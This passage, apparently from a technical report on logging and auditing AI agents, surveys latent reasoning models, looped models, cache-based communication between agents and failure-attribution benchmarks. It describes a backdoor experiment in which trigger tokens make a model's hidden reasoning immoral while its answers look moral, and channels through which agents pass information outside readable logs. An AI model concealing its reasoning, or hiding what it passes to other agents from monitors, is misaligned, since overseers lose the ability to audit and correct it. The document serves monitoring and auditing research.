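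*CODI* (2025) replaces the stages with a teacher and a student, which are two modes of the same model. The teacher learns to write out its reasoning, and the student learns to answer after a few continuous thoughts. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = a\,L_T + b\,L_S + \frac{c}{D}\sum_{l=1}^{D} \lVert u_l - w_l \rVert_1$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the weights of the three losses, $L_T$ is the loss on the teacher's written steps and answer, and $L_S$ is the loss on the student's answer. The last term compares the two modes at a single token just before the answer. At each of the $D$ layers, it pulls the student's activations $w_l$ toward the teacher's activations $u_l$. This trains the student to reach the teacher's internal state at that token without writing out the steps. CODI also passes each vector through a small trained network before feeding it back, so its $g$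 is not the identity.

CODI does better than Coconut on arithmetic. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reports that with GPT-2, CODI scored 42.2% and written reasoning scored 41.6%. With a Llama model of about a billion weights, written reasoning scored higher, at 59.4% to CODI's 56.0%.

### Looped layers

A looped or recurrent-depth model still writes a token at every step, but does more computation before each one. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion weights. It has three groups of layers. A prelude $P$ turns the tokens into vectors $e$, a core block $R$ updates a state $s$ again and again, and a coda $C$ turns the final state into next-token probabilities $p$:

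$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

Huginn's latent state starts as random noise. The model has only eight distinct layers, with two in the prelude, four in the core and two in the coda. When the core loops 32 times, each token passes through $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers in sequence.

During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random, with an average of about 32, so that the model would work with few loops or many. To save memory, they calculated weight updates through only the last eight loops. Huginn needed no examples of reasoning for this, only ordinary text. (The data did include a lot of math and code.)

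On GSM8K problems with written reasoning, Huginn solved none with one loop. With 32 loops it solved 34.8% under strict grading of the answer's format and 42.1% under lenient grading. After training on the same first 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 9.0% under strict grading and an ordinary model solved 1.8%. Later projects, including the Ouro models of October 2025, have continued with the design.

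These scores combine looping with written reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) used a system message to stop Huginn from writing out its steps, then varied the number of loops. Accuracy stayed well below Huginn's accuracy with written steps. Looping makes each of Huginn's written steps more powerful but doesn't replace them.

### What the logs would contain

Suppose the agent in the invented run used continuous thoughts instead of its 8,000 reasoning tokens. Its log would show the prompt, a marker, positions with no token ID, another marker, and the call that runs the login test. A logger that stores only text would drop those positions, and the tool call would seem to follow directly from the request.

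If the agent were a looped model, its log would look like any other. It would contain every token, including any reasoning tokens, but wouldn't show whether the model had run its core block four times or 64 times before writing `auth.py`. The cache, however, would be far larger. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a paper on looped models, notes that standard software stores separate keys and values for each loop. Stored this way, the cache for a model of Huginn's dimensions with 32 loops would need about 2.8 megabytes per token, or 64 gigabytes for the 23,000 tokens of the invented run.

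In Coconut and CODI, anyone with the weights, the complete prompt and the number of latent steps can recompute every latent vector, even though nobody can read one as a sentence. This is possible because $F$ and $g$ are fixed computations, as *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also describes them. The prompt and weights determine $z_1$, the prompt, weights and $z_1$ determine $z_2$, and so on to the last vector.

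For such a person, continuous thoughts leave a smaller gap in the log than withheld text does, because a deterministic stretch of latent reasoning, unlike sampled text, adds no information beyond what is in the prompt. For everyone else, continuous thoughts compare less favorably, because a provider can decrypt and disclose withheld text but can disclose a vector only as a list of numbers and someone's interpretation of them.

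Recomputing the vectors is somewhat harder than replaying text. In a text replay, the recorded tokens correct any errors at every position, but small rounding differences in one continuous thought carry over into the next. The vectors also have to be computed one after another. Neither problem is likely to matter much with six vectors, but both could with thousands.

Other designs include random draws, and then the prompt isn't enough. In a method called CoLaR, which Yerram, He and Choi (2026) describe in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, the model predicts an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each number in the next vector, and the software draws the vector at random:

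$$z_{t+1} = \mu_t + \sigma_t \,\varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Suppose the model predicts an average of 0.20 and a spread of 0.10 for one number in the first vector, and the random draw is 1.3. The vector then contains 0.20 + 0.10 × 1.3 = 0.33. An investigator with the weights can recompute the average and spread for the first vector, but not the random draw. They can't recompute even the average for the second vector, because it depends on the first vector. That part of the agent's state can be recovered only if the log has the vectors, the random draws or the seed that generated them.

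Yerram and colleagues' own method, C-MTP, also involves randomness but is easier to log. At each step the model samples a few tokens, and the software averages their input vectors to form the next continuous thought. A list of the sampled tokens is therefore enough to rebuild that thought exactly.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a design named PLaT whose log could mislead. A planner computes a deterministic series of vectors, and a separate decoder turns each one into a short piece of text that the planner never reads. The log would look like ordinary written reasoning, but changing a sentence in it would not change the later vectors. The edit would affect the run only through the stopping rule, which looks for the phrase that introduces the answer.

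Huginn is a borderline case. Its random starting state is not in the text, so strictly, the tokens don't determine its activations. But Geiping and colleagues designed the model so that its state would follow similar paths from different starting points, and they found that it does. A replay with new noise should therefore come close to the original. For an exact replay, saving the seed takes much less space than saving the noise, which would take about 243 megabytes for 23,000 tokens at two bytes per number.

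Huginn's optional features make it more important for the log to record the model's settings. The software can stop looping once another pass barely changes the next-token probabilities, so the number of loops varies from token to token. It can limit the cache to, say, 16 loops, with the 17th overwriting the first. It can also start each token from the previous token's final state instead of from noise, in which case an investigator can't process the recorded tokens in parallel, because each starting state depends on the token before it.

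| Design | What a text log shows of the reasoning | What a replay needs besides all the tokens, the weights and the usual settings |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, CODI | Nothing | Number of latent steps |
| PLaT | Text that the planner never reads | Number of latent steps |
| C-MTP | Nothing | The tokens averaged into each vector |
| CoLaR | Nothing | The vectors, the random draws or the seed |
| Huginn | Any written reasoning, but not the loops | Loops per token, starting noise or seed, cache and carry-over settings |

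### Longer problems

The published successes of continuous thought come mostly from problems with very short solutions. Yerram and colleagues tested what happens when the reasoning gets longer. They trained the same Llama model on four kinds of written solution: bare equations of about 25 tokens, full sentences of about 62, the longer explanations that a chat model normally writes, and solutions to MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. For each, they compared written reasoning with the continuous-thought methods:

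| Training solutions (Llama, 1 billion weights) | Written reasoning | CODI, best setting | C-MTP, two tokens per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, bare equations | 61.9% | 53.0% | 53.3% |
| GSM8K, full sentences | 53.7% | 47.8% | 43.5% |
| GSM8K, chat-model explanations | 44.0% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| MATH | 23.8% | 9.9% | 7.4% |

On MATH, the best latent method lost about 60% of the accuracy of written reasoning. Accuracy fell even more for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, from about 53% to under 15%. Using more vectors didn't help, as CODI scored 9.9% with ten and 7.9% with twenty.

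The two methods fail for different reasons. CODI has to fit every solution into a fixed number of vectors, which works only when most of the text is filler. C-MTP makes an early mistake, often in an equation, and builds on it. When Yerram and colleagues supplied correct vectors for the whole solution, C-MTP recovered 88% to 95% of the accuracy of written reasoning on the full-sentence problems, so averaging the tokens alone did little harm.

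Results also vary with the training setup. Published scores for Coconut on GSM8K with the same Llama model are 45.3%, 35.7% and 27.5%, although the last comes from random sampling at a fairly high temperature. Wang and colleagues, who reported the 27.5%, found that Coconut scored only 28.4% with a model three times as large. In their tests, CODI beat written reasoning on the two smaller models but fell slightly behind on the largest, scoring 57.2% against 58.9%. High temperature probably hurts written reasoning more than CODI, because it makes every written step less reliable, while CODI's vectors involve no sampling.

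None of this public work comes close to the 8,000 reasoning tokens of the invented run. The longest solutions in Yerram and colleagues' comparison average a few hundred tokens, and most of the models have 3 billion weights or fewer. The published training methods wouldn't allow an agent to do its long reasoning entirely in vectors, though a large company could have found better ones without publishing them.

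### Reading the vectors

The simplest way to read a continuous thought is to decode it as if the model were about to write a token. Multiplying the thought's vector by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens may show what the vector contains. Researchers call this method the logit lens.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe give the example of a word problem in which Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The steps to find her total time are $10 \times 3 = 30$, $5 \times 8 = 40$ and $30 + 40 = 70$. In a Coconut model, the most probable tokens at successive vectors included 30, then 40, then 70, so the model had apparently worked through the usual steps without writing them.

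They checked this at scale by searching the ten most probable tokens at each vector for a complete, correct solution. Depending on the model, they found one in 65% to 93% of the problems that the model answered correctly and in 24% to 36% of those it got wrong. When they searched for solutions borrowed from other problems, they found them in only 2% to 8% of cases, so chance alone does not explain the matches. The search could also take starting numbers from the question. When every number had to come from the vectors, the success rate for three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%. Those models seem to store the results of calculations but not the numbers that went into them.

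An investigator usually doesn't know the correct solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe guess a step from the decoded numbers, change one number in the question and check whether the decoded result changes as the guess predicts. If the Carmen problem had 4 crosswords instead of 3, the decoded 30 should become 40. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they could piece together a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. They could do this for far fewer of the wrong answers.

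Logic puzzles gave the opposite result. Hao and colleagues had decoded Coconut's vectors on ProsQA and seen what looked like a search through several paths at once. In one example, the most promising first step had a probability of 0.33, but after the next vector the model gave 0.87 to a concept on a different path. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the sequence of vectors short on the same kind of puzzle and found that the models nearly always gave the same answer even with no vectors, so they didn't need whatever search the vectors seemed to show.

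*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same patterns in models that could not have been using continuous thoughts. One control went through Coconut's training stages but received fixed, learned tokens where Coconut receives its own vectors. It showed the same apparent search, and on arithmetic it produced decodable intermediate results more often than CODI did. A readable pattern can therefore come from the training schedule or from ordinary problem solving, so it doesn't prove that the model reasons by passing vectors forward.

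They then removed the continuous thoughts from trained models:

| GPT-2 model | ProsQA, with and without the vectors | GSM8K, with and without the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% and 97.8% | 35.7% and 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% and 80.0% | 41.8% and 25.6% |
| Coconut with its training stages mixed | 96.0% and 91.8% | 30.8% and 39.1% |

On arithmetic, the vectors clearly matter for the first two models, but the third did better without them. Whether the vectors matter therefore depends on how the model was trained, even within one task. A further test by Aswal and colleagues supports the arithmetic result. They gave a model the vectors from one problem and the rest of its input from another, and the vectors could steer Coconut and CODI toward the first problem's answer. The vectors had no such effect on ProsQA.

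Chang and colleagues are more optimistic and interpret the vectors as faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps. Small edits to an early vector changed 21.5% or 24.1% of answers, depending on the kind of edit. But they chose these edits to favor the correct answer, so the result shows that a vector can influence the answer, not that it normally does. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. Moving a whole series of vectors from one problem to another changed 2.5% of answers, while moving written reasoning changed 95%, so by that measure the vectors affected the answer much less than written steps do.

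*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) helps explain why the evidence is so mixed. Liang and Pan trained CODI to update a number repeatedly, multiplying it by the next input, adding 1 and keeping the remainder after division by 50. With two updates, the intermediate result was readable in the vectors, and inserting the correct vectors into a corrupted run restored most of the correct answers, but only when those vectors were among the first two. Both intermediate results were readable with three updates, but usually only the last one or two were with four or more.

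They attribute this to how much of the earlier calculation the model can ignore. If one of the inputs is 10, the result can only be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, whatever the number was before. Most of the earlier history then stops mattering, so a model can do well by tracking only the end of the calculation. When they divided by a prime number, only an input of zero erased information in this way. Accuracy fell, and the readable steps weakened or disappeared.

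Looped models have been harder to interpret. Geiping and colleagues plotted Huginn's state over successive loops and saw it settle for some tokens, circle for others and drift steadily for a few. It settled most slowly at the key words of a question. The plots show where the model does more work, but not what it is computing. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* decoded the intermediate states into words and found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, but didn't rule it out.

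For short arithmetic, decoded vectors are a reasonable source of guesses about what the model computed, and changing the input is a good way to check those guesses. We have less reason to expect this to work for an agent's plans. Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model might not be readable in the same way if it learned latent reasoning during pretraining.

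### Detecting harmful reasoning without reading it

A monitor may not need to translate a vector into text if it can detect a warning sign in it. Ramjee tested this idea in *Ulterior Motives* (April 2026). The experiment used GPT-2, trained with Coconut's method, and 12,000 short social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning.

Ramjee trained the model to respond to two special tokens. The first armed it, so that its latent reasoning followed the immoral line while its answer stayed moral. The second released the immoral answer, but only if the model was armed:

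| Tokens in the prompt | Latent reasoning in training | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming token only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release token only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

In the first two rows the answers look almost the same, so a log of the text would not reveal the armed model. Ramjee trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the vectors from the last two rows, where the model's behavior differs, and then tested whether it could tell the first two rows apart. Using the first continuous thought, the probe was right 89.4% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later vector and reached 58.3% at the sixth, not much better than guessing, so a monitor that kept only the last vector would have detected little of the difference. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning early and suppressing the plan before it answers.

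A simpler possible explanation is that the probe detects a trace of the arming token, which appears in only one group of prompts in each comparison. That trace would naturally be strongest in the first vector after the prompt. A useful control would be a third token that the model had learned to ignore. If the probe also flagged prompts containing that token, it would be detecting unusual prompts rather than immoral reasoning.

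Even at face value, 89.4% accuracy is too low for a monitor of rare behavior. Suppose that one run in a hundred is armed and that the probe is equally accurate on armed and unarmed runs. In 10,000 runs, it would catch 89 of the 100 armed ones and raise about 1,050 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. Ramjee also cautions that the model was very small and had been deliberately trained to behave badly. Still, the experiment shows that someone could search an old log for such signs by recomputing Coconut's vectors from the prompts.

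### Whether deployed models reason this way

The main public evidence about a widely used model concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) states that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. The source called the technique "recurrent depth", which refers to the looped design rather than continuous thought.

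Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about being able to monitor its models' reasoning, and that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to this reply. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that Pachocki committed to keeping the models' written reasoning interpretable.

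If the figure is right, Astra still has to write out long reasoning. Doubling the depth of an ordinary 100-layer model, for example, gives each token 200 layers of computation in sequence. But if the ordinary model writes 3,000 reasoning tokens, as the agent in the invented run does before its first tool call, it gets up to 300,000 layers in sequence, because each token can build on the ones before it. Doubling the depth can't replace that much computation, though it can replace short stretches of written reasoning, and those might include the sentence a monitor is meant to catch.

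Some safety researchers objected to any step in this direction. Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Hashim explains that part of the concern is that once one company gives up some monitorability for performance, its competitors have a reason to do the same. A company with a looped model could also add more loops later, and outsiders couldn't directly tell.

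Looping is a less serious problem for logging than for monitoring. In a looped model that starts from a fixed state and carries nothing over between tokens, information reaches later tokens only through the cache, and the recorded tokens determine the cache. If Astra works this way, OpenAI could replay its runs just as it could replay those of an older model. That changes if Astra uses random starting states, varies its loops or passes a state from one token to the next, and Pachocki didn't say in his reply whether it does.

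OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) has a section of about 27 pages on monitorability, which includes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute and tests in which the model tries to evade a monitor. Such tests measure how much a reader can learn from the model's written reasoning. They can't by themselves identify the architecture, since an ordinary model can also write less than it computes.

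Regulators may learn more than customers about how well a model can be monitored. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report this. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers file that information with the EU's AI Office.

Developer documentation doesn't settle the question for other companies either. The Anthropic and Google guides described earlier explain how reasoning text reaches the client in summarized or encrypted form, but a model could produce all of that text and still loop its layers before each token. The public doesn't know whether any large commercial model uses continuous thoughts, or whether any besides Astra uses loops.

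### How an outsider could tell

An auditor can tell from an open-weight model's files whether it is built to reason without producing text. A looped model's configuration has a setting for the number of loops, and its code calls the same layers repeatedly. In a continuous-thought model, the code that generates text passes a vector back into the model where it would normally look up a token. The auditor should read the code that actually served the model, because an operator can change the number of loops without changing the weights.

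With a commercial model, an outsider can only look for indirect signs, such as how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning. A tester gives it problems that need a known number of steps, tells it to answer at once and keeps only the responses with a reasoning count of zero. If a new model manages many more steps than its predecessor, it is doing more computation per token or using that computation better. GPT-6 Astra's jump on math problems in the UK institute's tests is consistent with the report of looping, but also with better training or more ordinary layers.

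Timing is another sign. Each loop adds a full pass through the shared layers, so a model that loops more on difficult tokens should generate them more slowly. But network traffic, other users' requests and the provider's shortcuts for faster decoding also affect the delay customers see, so timing alone would rarely be convincing.

The size of an encrypted reasoning block is a weaker clue. A provider could put vectors in the block instead of text, and the customer's log would look much the same, except that the block would be much bigger. One vector of Huginn's width takes about 10 kilobytes, while a token of text takes only a few bytes. But a small block doesn't rule out continuous thoughts, because the provider could recompute the vectors from the prompt when the customer sends the block back.

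An auditor who can put questions to the provider will learn more from a few specific ones than from any of these tests:

- Does any vector pass from one generation step to the next, other than through the key-value cache?
- How many layers does each token go through in sequence, and does the number vary?
- Does the model use random numbers anywhere except in the choice of tokens?
- If so, does the provider keep the seeds or the vectors, and for how long?

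The auditor learns from the first two answers how much reasoning could have taken place without text, and from the last two whether anyone can still recover it.

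## Looking for state passed between agents outside their messages

Many systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own context and private reasoning, so a complete log has to cover all the agents and everything that passes between them. Agents ordinarily exchange text, but in some research systems they exchange activations or caches, and an agent can then answer a question using information that does not appear in its own log.

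### Agents that exchange text

Suppose the agent in the invented run hands the diagnosis to a subagent, an agent that works on one subtask in its own context. The subagent reads 2,000 tokens of source code, generates 5,000 reasoning tokens and returns a 120-token report attributing the failure to an expired authentication token. The report enters the first agent's context as a tool result. The first agent never receives the source code or the reasoning. If the subagent suspected another cause and dropped the idea, the first agent won't learn of it unless the subagent included it in the report.

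The subagent's internal values don't reach the caller either. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that a receiving agent tokenizes the message again and processes it from the lowest layer, so it doesn't use the sender's vectors. Apart from any files the subagent changed, only those 120 tokens pass between the two agents. To predict the caller's next step, an investigator needs the report but not the reasoning behind it. To find out why the subagent blamed the token, they need its log, which may lack reasoning for the same reasons as any other log. If the caller can send follow-up questions, the subagent's history also remains part of the system's state.

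The Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard for connecting agents from different vendors, aims to let agents exchange information "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools". A company whose agent uses another company's agent through the protocol can have every message between the two agents and still not know what the other agent read.

A customer who runs subagents on hosted models from their own harness has every request and response, though the reasoning is encrypted or summarized as usual. If the provider runs the subagents on its servers, the customer has only what the interface returns. Token counts may not separate the subagents' work; OpenAI's "pro" mode, for example, reports a combined total. The customer should check whether the service returns each subagent's instructions, tool calls and report, or only the lead agent's answer.

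### Agents that exchange vectors

Several research groups have tried to pass activations directly between agents, because writing a message takes time and reduces a large set of activations to a few words.

Ramesh and Li (2025) pass a single vector from one model to another in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*. Model A processes its prompt up to layer 26 and stops. Model B processes a different prompt up to the same layer. The software then replaces B's vector for the last token with A's, and B continues through its remaining layers and writes an answer.

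In one test, A's prompt placed a person at a landmark, such as Alice at the Acropolis of Athens, and B had to name the country. With two copies of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, B was right 2% of the time without communication, 77% of the time when A wrote it a message, and 83% of the time when it received A's vector. A single model given both prompts was right 86% of the time. In the vector case, B's log would contain a question about Alice and the answer "Greece", with no mention of Athens.

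Ramesh and Li also compared the method with a debate in which two models read and revise each other's written answers. The vector did better on five of seven benchmarks and tied on one. It did worse on grade-school math, scoring 64% against the debate's 75%.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, transfer a whole cache between different models. Both models process the same question. At each layer $n$, a small trained network $F_n$ combines the receiver's cache $C_n$ with the cache $C'_n$ from the corresponding layer of the other model, which they call the sharer:

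$$\tilde C_n = C_n + F_n(C_n, C'_n)$$

A trained gate controls which layers receive this addition. The receiver then answers from the combined cache $\tilde C_n$. In one timing test, a handoff by text took 1,596 milliseconds, including 1,312 to write an 80-token message. A handoff by cache took 445 milliseconds and produced no message.

Part of the improvement probably has little to do with communication. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 41.5% when Fu and colleagues only fine-tuned the receiver, 46.4% when they used a copy of the receiver as the sharer, and 48.0% when they used a different model. The copy contains no knowledge that the receiver lacks, so most of the gain over fine-tuning can't have come from another model's knowledge.

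Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, remove text from every exchange but the last. Their system, LatentMAS, uses several copies of one model, each with its own instructions. When it runs them as a chain, it works like this:

1. A planner processes the question and its instructions.
2. It takes up to 80 latent steps, feeding its top vector back in as in continuous thought. The model has no special training for this. Instead, a fixed matrix, computed from the model's own input and output tables, makes each vector resemble a token's input vector.
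3. The software copies the planner's cache at every layer and places it in front of the cache of the next agent, a critic.
4. The critic takes its own latent steps and passes the enlarged cache to a refiner, which does the same for a solver.
5. The solver writes the answer.

On AIME 2024 with an 8-billion-weight model, a chain of agents that exchanged text used 38,596 output tokens and solved 53.3% of the problems. LatentMAS used 8,953 and solved 56.7%, which is one more problem out of 30. It produced 77% less readable text, leaving out everything the planner, critic and refiner would have written. Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode" that converts the latent steps into text, but this text is an interpretation with the same limits as other decoded vectors.

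| Method | What passes between the agents | Accuracy compared with text | Cost compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation exchange | One vector | Up to 27% higher, but lower on grade-school math | Less than a quarter of the computation |
| Cache-to-Cache | A cache, translated for the other model | 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher | About 2.5 times faster |
| LatentMAS, agents in a chain | A cache, with latent steps | 2.8% higher | 4 times faster, 70.8% fewer output tokens |
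| LatentMAS, specialists and a summarizer | A cache, with latent steps | 4.6% higher | 4.3 times faster, 83.7% fewer output tokens |

The LatentMAS abstract reports accuracy gains of up to 14.6%, but these are gains over a single model, not over agents that exchange text.

Work in 2026 tried to make these transfers smaller or more widely usable. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) point out in *Latent Cache Flow* that Cache-to-Cache translates one token at a time and needs both models to have identical contexts, which agents with different jobs don't have. Their adapter sends a summary of what the receiver lacks, and was 8.5 times faster than text in early experiments. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache from only one layer.

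All of these systems are research prototypes that run on open-weight models. Customers of a commercial model can't build one through the normal interface, because it doesn't return or accept activations. The provider could build one on its own servers, and the message log would not show it.

### Shared prefixes and text the receiver never saw

Agents often share a cache simply to save time. Suppose two agents begin with the same 10,000 tokens of instructions. The server computes the cache for that prefix once, and both agents use it. Each agent's own prompt already contains every token the cache was computed from, so sharing it adds no information.

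But a cache can carry extra information if it comes from text that the receiver's prompt doesn't contain. Fu and colleagues showed this with a single model by placing worked examples before a question, computing the cache, and deleting the entries for the examples. The model scored 62.3% with the remaining entries, compared with 58.4% when the cache was computed from the question alone and 63.4% when the examples were left in place. The entries for the question therefore kept about four fifths of the benefit of the examples, much as deleted blocks left traces in the MEMENTO experiment.

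An investigator can't always tell which case applies from a system's name or label. KVCOMM reuses caches to save time, while KVComm, spelled with lowercase letters, transmits information between agents. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) lists RelayCaching as a communication method, while *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes it as a way to avoid repeating computation. The investigator should check whether every token used to compute the cache is in the receiver's prompt, in the same order and with the same text before it. If so, the receiver's log is enough. Otherwise, the investigator also needs the text from which the sender computed the cache.

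With that text, investigators can often rebuild the cache. In LatentMAS, the agents that pass on caches compute their latent steps without randomness, so an investigator can recompute those steps, as with Coconut. Rounding could matter more here, since three agents with 80 steps each take 240 latent steps in a row. Rebuilding the cache requires a log of the whole chain, not only the solver's log.

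### How much the passed cache matters

Receiving any well-formed cache might raise accuracy, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that the cache carried useful information. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiver a cache from the wrong example.

In their first setting, only the sender read the facts, which were four invented names, each paired with an invented code word. The receiver had to say which name went with a given word, and could get about 25% by guessing. With LatentMAS and an 8-billion-weight model, it answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had read irrelevant pairs, the receiver scored 23% to 25%. When the receiver was given another question's cache, it scored about 11%, and 64% of its answers matched the facts in that cache, so it was clearly using the cache's contents.

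In the other setting, the receiver could solve the problem alone. On grade-school math, science questions and medical questions, a cache from the wrong problem lowered the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by at most 1.5 percentage points. On the medical questions, the wrong cache lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while replacing the cache with zeros lowered it by 14.7. The drop with zeros came mostly from the model losing a usable input, so someone who tested only zeros might have wrongly concluded that it had lost important medical reasoning.

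Cheng and colleagues then ran the invented-names test on two other systems. With KVComm, which sent 11 of 36 layers in this test, accuracy was about 9 points higher than with a mismatched cache. They detected no transfer of the sender's facts with Cache-to-Cache. That result covers one released configuration, and Cache-to-Cache is meant for models that have read the same text, so it doesn't show that its reported benchmark gains are false.

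Having a cache from the same problem may matter more on harder problems. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) studied LatentMAS on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. With a 4-billion-weight model, passing the cache raised accuracy by 15 points. A cache from a different problem gave 8.33 of those points, and the other 6.67 depended on the cache coming from the same problem.

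An investigator should therefore worry most about a missing cache when the sender had read something the receiver hadn't. If both agents had the same question, the cache probably made less difference to whether the answer was right. It could still have changed the wording or the choice between two acceptable edits, which accuracy scores don't measure, so predicting exactly what the receiver would do next requires the right cache.

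Someone who has saved such a cache may be able to read part of it. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) trained an auditor on caches that one 4-billion-parameter model passed to another. On 2,000 groups of synthetic messages, the auditor recovered 99.5% of the facts. It also detected 93.1% of substituted messages, with false alarms on about 5% of genuine ones. An agent's cache after hours of debugging would be much harder to read, because the test messages had a known format that determined what kinds of facts to look for.

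### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

When a multi-agent system fails, its operator wants to know which agent made the mistake and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for this task built from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. Let $\tau$ be a failed run and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ the same run with agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ corrected. The decisive error is the earliest pair $(i,t)$ for which $\tau^{(i,t)}$ would have succeeded. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

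GPT-4o then read the logs. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best for finding the step, and it was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for picking a step at random. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy was close to zero.

Newer models do better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has the reader map how each step influenced later ones, and reports results with Claude Opus 5. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved the logs instead. They recorded 220 failures with each agent's full input and the system's configuration, both of which Who&When mostly lacks. In some tests, they also let the reader rerun the system from a suspected step.

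| Benchmark and conditions | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Opus 5, automatically generated systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, Opus 5, hand-built system | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' benchmark, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Same runs, with inputs and configuration | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Same runs, with the ability to rerun them | 66.7% | 33.3% |

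Missing information causes some of the errors. When Chen and colleagues removed only the agents' inputs, keeping the same runs and the same reader, step accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. They also judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from outputs alone.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests whether models can use logs to trace artificial failures to their source. One component in a chain selects a valid reference to the wrong record, and several steps later another component follows it and updates that record. With the full log, five models found the step where the error began between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time. With only the generic fields of OpenTelemetry or a similar standard, they nearly always noticed that the run had failed, but found that step at most 0.5% of the time.

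When Zhu and Pu removed only the field with the selected reference, every model scored zero. The benchmark has 108 pairs of runs in which the error began in different components, and without this field the two logs in each pair are identical. A reader that always gives the same answer to the same log can be right about at most one run in each pair. The models did worse because they could also choose other steps, such as the one where the failure became visible. A reader given such a log should say that the cause is undetermined, but two of the five models named a single cause for every ambiguous log of this kind, even after being told to check whether the evidence supported one.

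Other errors come from the model reading the log. When Opus 5 read the automatically generated systems' logs one step at a time, it found the right step in 42.4% of cases. GPT-4o, also reading step by step, found it in 15.3% of cases without the task's correct answer and 25.5% with it. Both models read the same logs, so information missing from the logs can't explain the difference between their results. Hidden reasoning can't explain it either, because the agents in those systems ran on GPT-4o, which doesn't generate any.

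Some disagreements about which agent to blame are about what counts as the cause, so even a perfect record of the agents' states would not settle them. Suppose the subagent wrongly blames the expired token, and a reviewing agent meant to catch such mistakes approves the report. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the subagent made the decisive error. Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer, because the run could still have been saved until the reviewer approved the report.

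Higher scores can also reflect flaws in a benchmark. Each of the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro is a successful run with one error inserted, according to *ReCast* (2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the benchmark's single-agent runs because models already found nearly all the errors. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that in one of the agent systems, no reasoning follows the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports only how much a method improves on guessing from position.

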